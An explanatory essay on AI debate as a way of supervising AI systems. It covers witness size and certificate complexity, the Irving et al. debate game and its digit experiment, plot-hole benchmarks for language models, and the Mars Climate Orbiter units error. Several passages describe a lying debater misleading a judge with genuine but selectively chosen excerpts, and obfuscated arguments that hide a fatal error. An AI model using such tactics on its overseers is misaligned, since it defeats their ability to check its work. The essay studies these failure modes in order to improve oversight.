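# Which flaws in a large artifact can be shown by a short excerpt, and what that means for AI debate

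## What a witness is, and how a debate uses one

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, such as whether a program contains a serious bug, before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and theorists have been refining it since.

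The judge in such a debate reads only a small part of the work, so a debater may not be able to show the judge every defect. A debater can show a misspelt street name on page 212 of a novel by giving the judge that page. Poor pacing is harder to show, because each page of a slow novel may be good on its own.

An *artifact* is a large finished work under judgment, such as a novel, a codebase, a plan, a manual, or a proof. A *whole-artifact flaw* is a defect that nobody can see by reading any one part of the artifact alone. Contradictions between chapters and poor pacing are both examples. Two short quotations may prove a contradiction, but it is far from obvious what would prove poor pacing.

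### Witnesses and their size

A *witness* is an exhibit that proves a claim to someone who checks only the exhibit and need not trust whoever produced it. *Witness size* is the number of separate places in the artifact that the smallest witness must include, so a long scene and a short one each count as 1.

In a simplified example, a book has 1,000 scenes, each either slow or not, and any reader can tell which by reading that scene alone. To prove that at least one scene is slow, a debater shows one slow scene. To prove that no scene is slow, the debater has to show all 1,000, because any scene left out might be slow. Proving that more than half are slow takes 501 slow scenes, because 500 is exactly half and there might be no others. Proving that an odd number are slow takes all 1,000 scenes, because even one unseen scene could change the answer.

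In each case, a set of scenes is a witness if the claim stays true no matter what the other scenes contain. The same test determines how many scenes are needed to refute a false claim.

| Claim about the 1,000 scenes | Scenes needed to prove it, if true | Scenes needed to refute it, if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some scene is slow | 1 | 1,000 |
| No scene is slow | 1,000 | 1 |
| At least 100 scenes are slow | 100 | 901 |
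| More than half are slow | 501 | 500 |
| An odd number are slow | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The top two rows correspond to two classes in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. *NP* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a witness that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *coNP* is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such a witness.

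If a club with 1,000 members contains fifty people no two of whom have ever met, a list of their names is a witness, and checking it means checking 1,225 pairs. If the club contains no such group, there is no obvious list that would show this, because the claim is about every possible group of fifty. Similarly, a critic can point to a flaw in an artifact, but the claim that the artifact has no flaw is about every part of it.

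### Places to read and time to compute

The analogy with NP is limited because NP and coNP classify problems by computing time and let the checker read the whole input. A computer with the whole book and a label on each scene could settle every claim in the table in one pass with a counter, and could compute an average in one pass too. Even checking every pair of scenes for a contradiction would take only a little over eight minutes for 1,000 scenes, which make 499,500 pairs, at a millisecond per pair. All these questions are easy by the standard of computing time, so that standard doesn't distinguish "some" from "odd".

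For a judge who reads excerpts, they differ in the number of places to read. This number is called *certificate complexity*, "certificate" being another word for witness. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, define it for functions that take n yes-or-no facts and return a yes or no. For a given input, it is the size of the smallest set of facts that fixes the answer, whatever the remaining facts are. For the function, it is the largest such size over all inputs. Dahiya and Mahajan (2022), in *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank*, list the values for the standard functions, and the numbers in the table follow from theirs with n set to 1,000.

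Dahiya and Mahajan's paper also includes a fact that shows what a debater contributes. Suppose a reader has no help and must choose which scenes to open, one after another. For any claim that depends only on how many scenes are slow (and is not trivially true or false), some books force this reader to open all 1,000. The worst case is therefore the same for "some scene is slow" and "an odd number of scenes are slow". A helper who already knows the book and points to the right pages cuts the reading for the first claim from 1,000 scenes to 1, but saves nothing for the second.

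That is as far as a single helper with an exhibit can go. A debate adds a second helper with the opposite interest.

### The debate game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two agents receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss and neither has a reason to help the other cover something up. Irving and colleagues hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which is an empirical claim.

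Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The agents follow this one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to the two places. An agent who jumps to another line, for example if Alice suddenly proposes Hawaii, concedes the point. An agent also wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Human debating contests work differently, and Irving and colleagues note that judges may need explicit instruction on this. The rule keeps a debate short, because the players follow only one branch of the huge tree of points and counterpoints on a question.

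In a debate about whether an artifact has a flaw, the *critic* says it does and the *defender* says it does not. When the artifact is too large for the judge to read, the debaters reveal small parts of it in their statements.

Irving and colleagues tried this last arrangement on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then they had two agents, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, take turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. This was an early sign of how much *commitment* matters, meaning that a debater states a full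 answer beforehand and may not change it. This was a toy experiment that involved no language, and the agents could use the judge itself to search for good moves. Still, six pixels picked by opponents helped the judge more than six picked at random.

### From one exhibit to a long exchange

Irving and colleagues use a hierarchy of complexity classes to describe which problems such a game can settle in principle. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program H, which reads what it receives and returns yes or no, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power.

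In the simplest case there are no debaters, and the program answers the question q by itself, as H(q). The questions it can handle make up the class P, those that a computer can answer quickly without help. With one debater, who may present an exhibit x, the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) accept. The questions that can be handled this way make up the class NP, and x is called the witness.

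With two agents, Alice presents x and Bob replies with y. The answer is now yes if *there is an x such that for all y* the program accepts. "Alaska is the best destination" has this form. The claim compares Alaska with every other place, so no exhibit about Alaska alone can prove it. But two moves can settle it if the judge can compare two destinations. Alice names Alaska, and Bob names the best rival he can find. If Alaska beats that rival, it beats them all. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

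Irving and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that for any problem in PSPACE there is a quick judge such that best play by both sides gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula of the form "there is an x₀ such that for all x₁ there is an x₂ …", ending in a quick check. The formula can be read as a game in which Alice fills in the "there is" slots and Bob fills in the "for all" slots. If the formula is true, Alice has a good first move, a good second move whatever Bob replies, and so on until the check comes out in her favour. If it is false, Bob can always reply so that the check comes out in his. The judge only runs the final check. The idea is older than AI debate; Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace it to work on "alternating" computing machines by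 Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says 169. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range, and she answers 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. The true counts are 95 and 73, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice must now split her 74 between 501 to 750 and 751 to 1,000, where the true counts are 37 and 36, so at least one of her new numbers must be wrong. After about ten rounds, only a single number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had said 168 and kept to the true counts, Bob would have had no false count to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a short debate can settle a count over an extremely long list.

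The same procedure works on the book. The claim "An odd number of scenes are slow" had a witness of 1,000 scenes, the largest possible. In a debate, the critic says whether the number of slow scenes is odd or even in each half of the book, and the defender picks the half they dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after ten rounds, one scene is left. The judge reads only that scene to decide a claim that no short exhibit could prove. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that reading around 20 bits can be enough for an input of a million bits.

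### Why the defender need not prove flawlessness

Now suppose a book has no slow scenes. Without a critic, the defender would have to show the judge all 1,000 scenes to prove it. In a debate, the defender only has to claim "no scene is slow". The claim has the form "for all y, scene y is not slow", and the critic chooses y. Whichever scene the critic picks, the judge reads it and finds it brisk, so the critic loses. If the book did have a slow scene, the critic would show that one and win. In both cases the judge reads one scene and reaches the right verdict.

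A critic with every reason to produce a flaw may still miss one, so the critic's failure is evidence that the artifact has no flaw, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the critic finds flaws. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a one-half chance that the book has a slow scene, and the critic finds such a scene four times in five when one exists. If the critic finds none, the chance of a slow scene drops to one sixth. With a critic who finds it only one time in five, the chance drops only to four ninths, and the judge has learned almost nothing. Theorem 1 avoids this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited power.

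### What the theory takes for granted

Unlimited power is one of several assumptions in the theory, and real artifacts put pressure on all of them.

The excerpts have to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin. With a finished text, it is mostly enough to let the judge look up the quoted page. A genuine excerpt can still mislead, depending partly on what the rules let a debater show. In the digit experiment, the liar's successes clustered on 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that agents could reveal only bright pixels. An honest agent could have refuted the 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rule did not let agents show that a stroke was missing.

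The debaters must also be able to find the witness. Li and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 requires Bob to identify which of Alice's statements is false, and that this may be far harder than making the statements was for Alice. Debaters with limited computing power may then face an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

A defender can sometimes find an error by checking at random, without skill. Li and colleagues discuss a claim that rests on a majority of published papers, and the same arithmetic applies to the book. Suppose the critic claims that more than half of the 1,000 scenes are slow and lists 667 of them. If the claim is false, at least 167 of the listed scenes are not slow, so a defender who opens one at random has about a one-in-four chance of catching an error. Ten draws raise that to about 94%. But if the critic lists exactly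 501 scenes, one wrong entry is enough to defeat the claim, and the defender may have to check the entire list to find it. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater who rests a claim on so thin a margin therefore loses. That seems reasonable where the judgments are fuzzy, but it also means that a critic who correctly lists the slow scenes in a book with exactly 501 of them cannot win that way. Random draws are also unlikely to find a single hidden flaw. If only one scene in 1,000 is slow, a random draw has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it, so somebody has to know where it is.

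Finally, the judge has to be able to check what the debaters show. The theory assumes a judge who has limited time but never makes mistakes. People do make mistakes, and they tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. But they can sometimes check a step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed to one inference in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. A careful judge might still see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave the question to experiments.

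Their more awkward worry is about judgments that have to weigh many pieces of evidence together. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine as simply as by addition. The slow scenes in the imaginary book combine that way, because every claim about the book was about a count. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether the procedure gives the right answer when the pieces combine in some other way.

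## A contradiction between two chapters of a story

Two Sherlock Holmes novels give different locations for the war wound of Dr Watson, who narrates most of the stories. In *A Study in Scarlet*, a bullet hits his shoulder and shatters the bone, as The Consulting Detective's *a movable wound* (2014) recounts. In the next novel, *The Sign of Four*, the bullet went through his leg. The philosopher David Lewis used the discrepancy in 1978 as an example of fiction that contradicts itself. It is about as simple as a whole-artifact flaw can be. Neither passage looks wrong alone, but a critic can show the flaw with one quotation from each novel.

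The two quotations alone don't prove a contradiction, however, because a soldier can be shot twice. They conflict only because readers understand that Watson has a single wound. Lewis assumes this in a later postscript, *Truth in Fiction PS*: "he had only one wound, despite the discrepancy over its location." Some readers have tried to explain the discrepancy. One theory, reported in Futility Closet's *A Double Man* (2022), is that Watson was bending over when he was shot, so the bullet passed through his leg and lodged in his shoulder. That would remove the contradiction, but readers invented it. Whether a defender in a debate may use such inventions matters a good deal.

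### Planting a contradiction

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested how well language models find plot holes. They concentrate on continuity errors, meaning contradictions of something the story has already established, and they define them formally. Let F be the set of all statements that are true in a story f, and let φₑ be one of them. Then φₑ is a continuity error if

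isTrue(f, F without φₑ) ⟹ isTrue(f, not φₑ).

In words, set one statement aside, and the rest of the story implies its opposite.

Stories leave much unsaid, so a second version of the definition, based on an idea from Lewis, lets readers use their ordinary beliefs wherever the story gives no reason to drop them. No Holmes story needs to mention that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because readers assume that Holmes's London is laid out like the real one. Readers can detect some plot holes only by using such beliefs. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, and reporters then spend the film trying to find out what his last word meant. Readers wonder who heard it because they assume that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone.

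To test models on stories with known errors, Ahuja and colleagues planted errors in old fairy tales, myths and historical fiction. A language model divides a story into three acts, lists the facts that the first act establishes, and picks out those that matter moderately to the plot. It then rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false. The researchers join the original first act to the second and third acts of the rewritten version. In one resulting story, refugees fill a road on a "late October afternoon", and later in the story they plod through morning mist under blooming branches.

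Some edits didn't produce a real contradiction, so a model filtered out the obvious failures, and at least three people then judged each remaining story. They accepted about 70% of these, which left 207 stories with an error that most of the annotators recognised. The FlawedFictions test set combines these with 207 unaltered stories, for a total of 414 stories averaging about 730 words. A second set has 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words.

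A model taking the test has to decide whether a story contains an error and, if so, identify both the sentences that contain the error and the earlier sentences they contradict. The score for locating errors gives credit on a flawed story only if the model names the right passages, and on a sound story if the model reports no error.

| | Accuracy, short stories | Locating, short stories | Accuracy, longer stories | Locating, longer stories |
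|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model checking its findings | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Comparing sentences in pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The human readers, nine undergraduates studying English, read 50 of the short stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as they did but made different mistakes. The students missed 36% of the flawed stories and the model only 17%, but when the students reported an error, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the model.

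On the longer stories, o1 had the best score for locating errors, 0.53, barely more than a program would get by always answering "no error". Most of o1's score came from correctly reporting no error in sound stories, and it located the planted contradiction in only 12% of the flawed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet located it in 47%, but its overall score was much lower because it also reported errors in nearly nine out of ten sound stories.

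Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be a more useful critic in a debate than o1, because a defender can answer a false alarm, but no one else will point out a flaw the critic misses. Suppose half of all stories contain a contradiction and the judge never accepts a false claim of one. If a critic with o1's record fails to establish a contradiction, the chance that the story has one falls from 50% to 47%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's record, it falls to 35%.

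These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, so they are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) still gives o3-mini's 63% accuracy as the level of a large commercial model. In a more recent test, on much longer stories, models did far better.

### Finding a pair and checking one

A story of 3,000 sentences contains about 4.5 million pairs of sentences, any of which might conflict. A fast program could go through them all, but a person or a language model that reasons about each pair in writing could not. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the number of possible contradictions grows at least with the square of the number of sentences. They also found that reasoning models often stuck with one mistaken hypothesis and reached a wrong answer. Letting o1 and o3-mini reason at greater length did not improve their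 scores for locating contradictions.

Checking a pair that someone else has found is much easier. The researchers allowed annotators five minutes to check a story with its suspected error marked, and students fifteen minutes to search an unmarked one. The difference should be far larger for a novel, because the text to search grows while the two marked passages stay the same length. GPT-4o was right only 60% of the time on unmarked stories, but it was good enough to filter out failed edits once the researchers had marked the changed lines. People still rejected about three in ten of the stories that passed this filter, and they could read the complete story. A judge who saw only the two marked passages would have a harder time, and one of the weakest entries in the table shows why.

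### The passage that reconciles the other two

That entry is a program that compares sentences in pairs, using a small language model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another. The model is right 91% of the time on a standard test of that skill. Ahuja and colleagues ran the program on every ordered pair of sentences in each story. It reported an error in all of the flawed stories and in more than nine out of ten sound ones, and it scored 0.04 at locating errors.

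Part of the explanation is the number of sentence pairs. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs, so a program that is wrong about one pair in a hundred will raise about 16 false alarms per story. A more interesting reason, given by Ahuja and colleagues, is that two sentences can seem to contradict each other when read alone but agree in context.

In one of the fairy tales in their study, for example, a dragon begins a sleep that will last a year, but his brothers wake him and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers when it summarised the tale, so its summary has a sleeping dragon chasing a prince. The original is consistent, but a critic could quote only the sentences about the year-long sleep and the chase. A judge who saw just those two would conclude that the author had made a mistake, because the passage in which the brothers wake the dragon would be missing.

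The same example shows the risk of letting a judge read a summary instead of the book. The study detected contradictions in 31% of the 200 original fairy tales, but in 45% of the summaries produced by even the best summariser.

Sometimes no single sentence resolves an apparent contradiction. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller on his way to the king of Denmark spends Christmas Eve at Halvor's cottage with a white bear, and the bear chases off a pack of trolls. A year later, a troll asks whether Halvor still has his big cat. Halvor answers that she is lying under the stove and now has seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Halvor is bluffing. The tale never says so, but it is clear because the troll fears the "cat" and Halvor wants the trolls to stay away.

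Models of that period seem to have been particularly weak on this point. In a variant of the test, Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o repair each flawed story by adding a passage that explained the contradiction away, and used the repaired stories as the sound ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on this variant than on the ordinary test. Nobody checked the repairs, so some of the "sound" stories may still have contained an error, and the true drop may be smaller.

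A critic who presents two conflicting passages is therefore also implicitly claiming that nothing in the book reconciles them. The full claim has the form "there is a pair of passages such that, for every other passage, the pair still conflicts", which is the same form as "Alaska is the best destination".

It also means that two quotations are not strictly a witness, because the brothers might wake the dragon in any scene the judge hasn't read. The smallest witness for a plot hole is therefore the whole book. In a debate, the judge reads only the two passages and whatever the defender quotes in reply. If the defender has every reason to find a reconciling passage and produces none, the judge has good grounds to think none exists.

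The defender's search is also much easier than the critic's. Once the critic has named a pair, the defender can go through the 3,000 sentences once to look for a passage that reconciles them. Without debaters, a program that checked every pair against every possible third sentence would have to test about 13.5 billion combinations, which would take 156 days at a millisecond each.

### An exchange over a birth date

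In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had language models write stories of up to 100,000 words. One of the stories contains a good pair of passages to argue over. It is about a videotape that implants false childhood memories in anyone born after 1990. In chapter 13, a character called Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. Chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963.

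Suppose a critic shows a judge these two lines. The defender could quote a passage about what the tape does and argue that Vale is wrong about her own past. Given these three passages, the judge should probably side with the defender. The critic then quotes a fourth passage, which limits the tape's effect to people born after 1990. Both dates make Vale an adult by 1990, so the tape cannot explain the discrepancy. The defender can still look for another explanation, perhaps a scene in which Vale lies about her age or someone forges her papers. If the book has no such scene, the defender loses, and the judge has read only four short passages out of 100,000 words.

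This works because each reply has to come from the book. A defender who could make things up would always have an answer, such as that Watson was bending over when he was shot. But a rule that allowed only explicit statements would be too strict, since it would count Halvor's bluff as an error. The judge has to distinguish what a reader would naturally infer from what a debater has invented, and people will sometimes disagree about that. The hardest case for a short exchange is probably a novel that gradually reveals its narrator to be unreliable. The narrator's unreliability could reconcile almost any two passages, but no single quotation would establish it.

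Even a real contradiction may be a minor flaw. The contradiction about Watson's wound doesn't harm the plot of either novel, and FlawedFictions treats harmless and fatal errors alike. A critic who wants to show that a book is badly plotted has to argue separately that the contradiction matters.

### Errors that fit the format and errors that don't

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of quotations as its standard evidence of an error. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, dates from March 2026 and gives models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checking model, OpenAI's o4-mini, searches each story for 19 types of error in five categories. For each error, it records a quotation, the passage the quotation contradicts, the location of both, and why they conflict.

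The two passages are often far apart. The average distance is 31% of the story's length for geographical contradictions and about 30% for conflicting dates. Someone reading one chapter at a time would have little chance of noticing the contradiction.

The benchmark's main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest, at 0.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.52 and GPT-4o scored 0.71. The worst of the 21 systems scored 3.66. All 21 date from 2025 or earlier.

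The true numbers are certainly higher. To measure what the checker misses, Li, Guo and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists each found fewer than 200 of the errors, but they earned a dollar per story and read all 200 stories within two days, so they probably didn't read carefully.

The scores also depend heavily on the checker. Wan and Chen used the same scoring rule with a newer checking model and modified instructions, and measured 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly fifty times GPT-5's figure. The later model is unlikely to make fifty times as many errors. The scores are useful for comparing models under one checker, but they don't measure how many contradictions a story really has.

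Most of the 19 types fit the two-passage format well. For example, a character's eyes are green in chapter 4 and brown in chapter 8, or a captain's surname changes between paragraphs. Other types fit it less well, and the checker's instructions require a second passage only "if applicable". When a story introduces a mystery and never returns to it, the critic can quote only the introduction. When the flaw is that a character suddenly has a skill, the critic can quote the scene that shows the skill but can only assert that no earlier scene accounts for it. The defender wins by quoting a scene where the character learned it.

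Shifts of tone pose a different problem, because the judge needs to know what sort of book it is. The instructions give the example of somebody slipping on a banana peel at a solemn funeral. A critic can easily quote both sentences, but they don't contradict each other, and the joke would be a blunder in a tragedy but might be the best moment in a black comedy. Shifts of style are even harder to show, because a critic can find two sentences of very different complexity in almost any novel. The defender can reply with a dozen more that are alike, and the dispute becomes about proportions, as it does with pacing.

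The checker's results are consistent with this. It found 35% of the planted errors of narration and style, and 57% to 63% of those in each of the other four categories. Style errors also showed almost no tendency to occur in the same stories as other errors, whereas the factual kinds often appeared together. This suggests that style errors have a different cause, but it doesn't prove that the format makes them hard to find.

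Some contradictions fit the debate format badly, even though every part of them is factual, because showing them requires many passages at once. A schedule, for example, may fail only when all its parts are combined.

### Reading a whole novel for contradictions

A longer story has more room for contradictions, but a model reading it does not report proportionally more. In September 2026, Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro check complete stories for contradictions. It reported an average of 3.7 per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. At the rate for the shortest stories, it would have reported more than 18 in the longest.

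Other evidence suggests that the reader missed contradictions in the longer stories, though those stories might have been more consistent. Li, Guo and colleagues found that errors increased roughly in line with length in the shorter stories they studied. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) describes stories that models built up over 20 steps. Stopping after 10 would have missed 37% of the eventual contradictions in one group of models and 56% in another, not far from the half expected if contradictions appeared at a steady rate. Wan and Chen conclude that a model cannot list every contradiction in a text that long.

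They address this by limiting what the model has to list, but not what it may read. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and ask only for contradictions whose later half comes after it. The earlier half may be anywhere in the story. In a 100,000-word story, this covers about 19% of all possible pairs of passages. A critic preparing for a debate could cover all the pairs by repeating the process for each of the story's ten 10,000-word sections.

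To check that the model could still remember the beginning of a story, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, with the two halves of a contradiction up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120. A weaker model they had tried earlier found 93% of those in the shorter stories but only 53% of those in the longer ones. The best models in early 2025 struggled with 2,700 words, although that test is not really comparable to this one. Wan and Chen's planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, and they warn that the result doesn't show whether the model can find subtle contradictions.

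The model was less reliable on consistent passages. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the model reported six of them as contradictions of the kind under test. Their procedure has no defender. In a debate, if a critic presented one of those six pairs, the opponent would only need to explain how both statements could be true.

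## Two software modules that disagree about units: the Mars Climate Orbiter

Two parts of a computer system can contradict each other, just as two chapters of a novel can. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft because one program wrote numbers in one unit and another read them as if they were in a different unit.

Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the Orbiter and ran it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file that the spacecraft engineers sent to the navigators.

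### A number in the wrong unit

The Orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel sped them up, so the craft periodically had to fire small thrusters to slow the flywheels down. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course, and the navigators needed to know by how much.

A program on the ground, SM_FORCES, calculated the *impulse* of each thruster firing (its force multiplied by its duration) and wrote it to a file that the navigation software used. The file's specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the software underestimated every firing by a factor of 4.45.

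Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the errors built up over a nine-month journey. The last course correction, on 15 September, was meant to bring the Orbiter within 226 km of Mars. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate of that distance fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The craft could survive as low as 80 km. On 23 September it passed behind Mars, and nobody heard from it again. When the navigators redid the calculation with corrected data, they got 57 km.

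### Two lines that prove the error

To show this flaw, a critic would start with the specification. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) specifies the same kind of file for Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft in the same programme. One line gives the unit of the impulse value as "Newton seconds". In the sample file at the end of the document, a thruster's record ends with "IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000", with no unit.

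The output number has no unit, so a value of 0.44 could be in either unit, and quoting it alongside the specification doesn't prove a mismatch. The critic also has to show where the number came from, for example by quoting the line of SM_FORCES that uses thruster data in pounds. With that line, the critic no longer needs the output value, so the smallest witness consists of one line from the specification and one from the code.

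A critic who couldn't see the code could use the thruster's rating instead. The sample record also lists a pulse length of 0.10 seconds, so an impulse of 0.44 newton-seconds means a force of 4.4 newtons. If the manufacturer's data sheet lists about the same force, the file is in newton-seconds. In pound-seconds, the same impulse would appear as 0.099. This witness draws on three places: the specification, the output and the data sheet.

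This could happen even if both programs were internally consistent, since a program can use either pounds or newtons throughout without error. SM_FORCES was at fault only because the specification required newtons.

Something elsewhere might reconcile the two lines, as with two passages in a novel. It would have to be a step that multiplies the number by 4.45 before the navigation software uses it. A defender looking for that step only has to follow the number from one program to the other, not read all the software.

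A critic who does not yet suspect the units could be helped by a rule that requires the defender to state, for every number that passes between programs, its unit when written and its unit when read. If the defender says "newton-seconds" for both, the critic quotes SM_FORCES, and if the defender says "pound-seconds" for both, the critic quotes the navigation software. To answer truthfully, the defender has to give two different units and so concede the flaw. The critic can check these statements one program at a time, which is much easier than searching two programs for a pair of conflicting lines.

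### Why nobody found it for five months

In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, director Edward Stone called the mistake a "simple error." It was simple to show, but the people who noticed its effects didn't have the code.

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because the files had formatting errors and incorrect data about the craft's orientation. Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators when a firing took place, and they estimated its effect themselves. They began using corrected files in April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that these files understated the effect of the firings.

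The navigators could not easily measure the size of the error. They tracked the craft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which measures only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. If they could have seen that every push was recorded as 4.45 times too small, they would probably have recognised the number.

The Orbiter's own computer produced better evidence. It also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

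The navigators also knew too little about the craft to rule out other explanations. The engineers had planned to turn it over once a day, which would have cancelled the effect of sunlight on the panel. They dropped the plan without telling the navigators, so the thrusters fired many more times than the navigators expected. The navigators raised the discrepancies by email instead of filing a formal report, and the spacecraft engineers did not understand their concern. JPL was running three Mars missions at the time, and the Orbiter had one navigator and a team leader.

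Testing should have caught the error earlier. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested SM_FORCES from end to end against the specification. Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, said that "our systems designed to recognize and correct human error failed us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators and the spacecraft engineers discussed the discrepancies, and two days later they found the units error. They already knew something had gone badly wrong, so the search was easier than it would have been in April. Still, how quickly they found the error suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. A debate would give the critic a strong reason to look, but the critic would also need access to both teams' files.

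Even access to all the relevant information may not be enough to find a contradiction. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, describes a type of failure called an "undrawn conclusion", in which an agent's own records contain every premise of a contradiction but the agent never puts them together.

### Programs that AI agents build in parts

AI coding agents now often divide work as Lockheed Martin and JPL did. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this on 652 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, two agents each add a feature to their own copy of a program, and they can message each other. The researchers then merge the two versions and run the tests for both features.

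One GPT-5 agent writing both features succeeded on 315 tasks, while two agents splitting them succeeded on only 183. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 307 and 168. The features were the same, so the drop must come from dividing the work. These figures don't measure exactly how often two working parts fail together, because some features would have failed even without a partner.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but they didn't raise the success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on about 28% of tasks with or without them. Merging software reports a conflict when two people change the same lines. The agents seem to have concentrated on preventing these conflicts, but two versions can merge without one and still rest on incompatible assumptions.

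Better organisation can remove much of this penalty. *Relic* (2026) describes a newer system for running teams of agents and tests it on the same benchmark. Of the 47 pairs of features tested, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded on 26, two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement succeeded on 13, and two agents using Relic succeeded on 28.

The share of failures that come from mismatched interfaces varies widely between experiments. In *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), two agents each wrote half of the methods in a *class*, a unit of code whose methods share data. One agent was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which look items up by name. When the agents had full descriptions of the methods, the combined classes passed 58% of their tests, compared with 89% for classes written by a single agent. With only the methods' names and inputs, the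 figures were 25% and 56%. A program that compared the two halves found a structural conflict in 78 (63%) of the 124 combined classes that failed. That share is probably much higher than usual, since the instructions encouraged conflicts.

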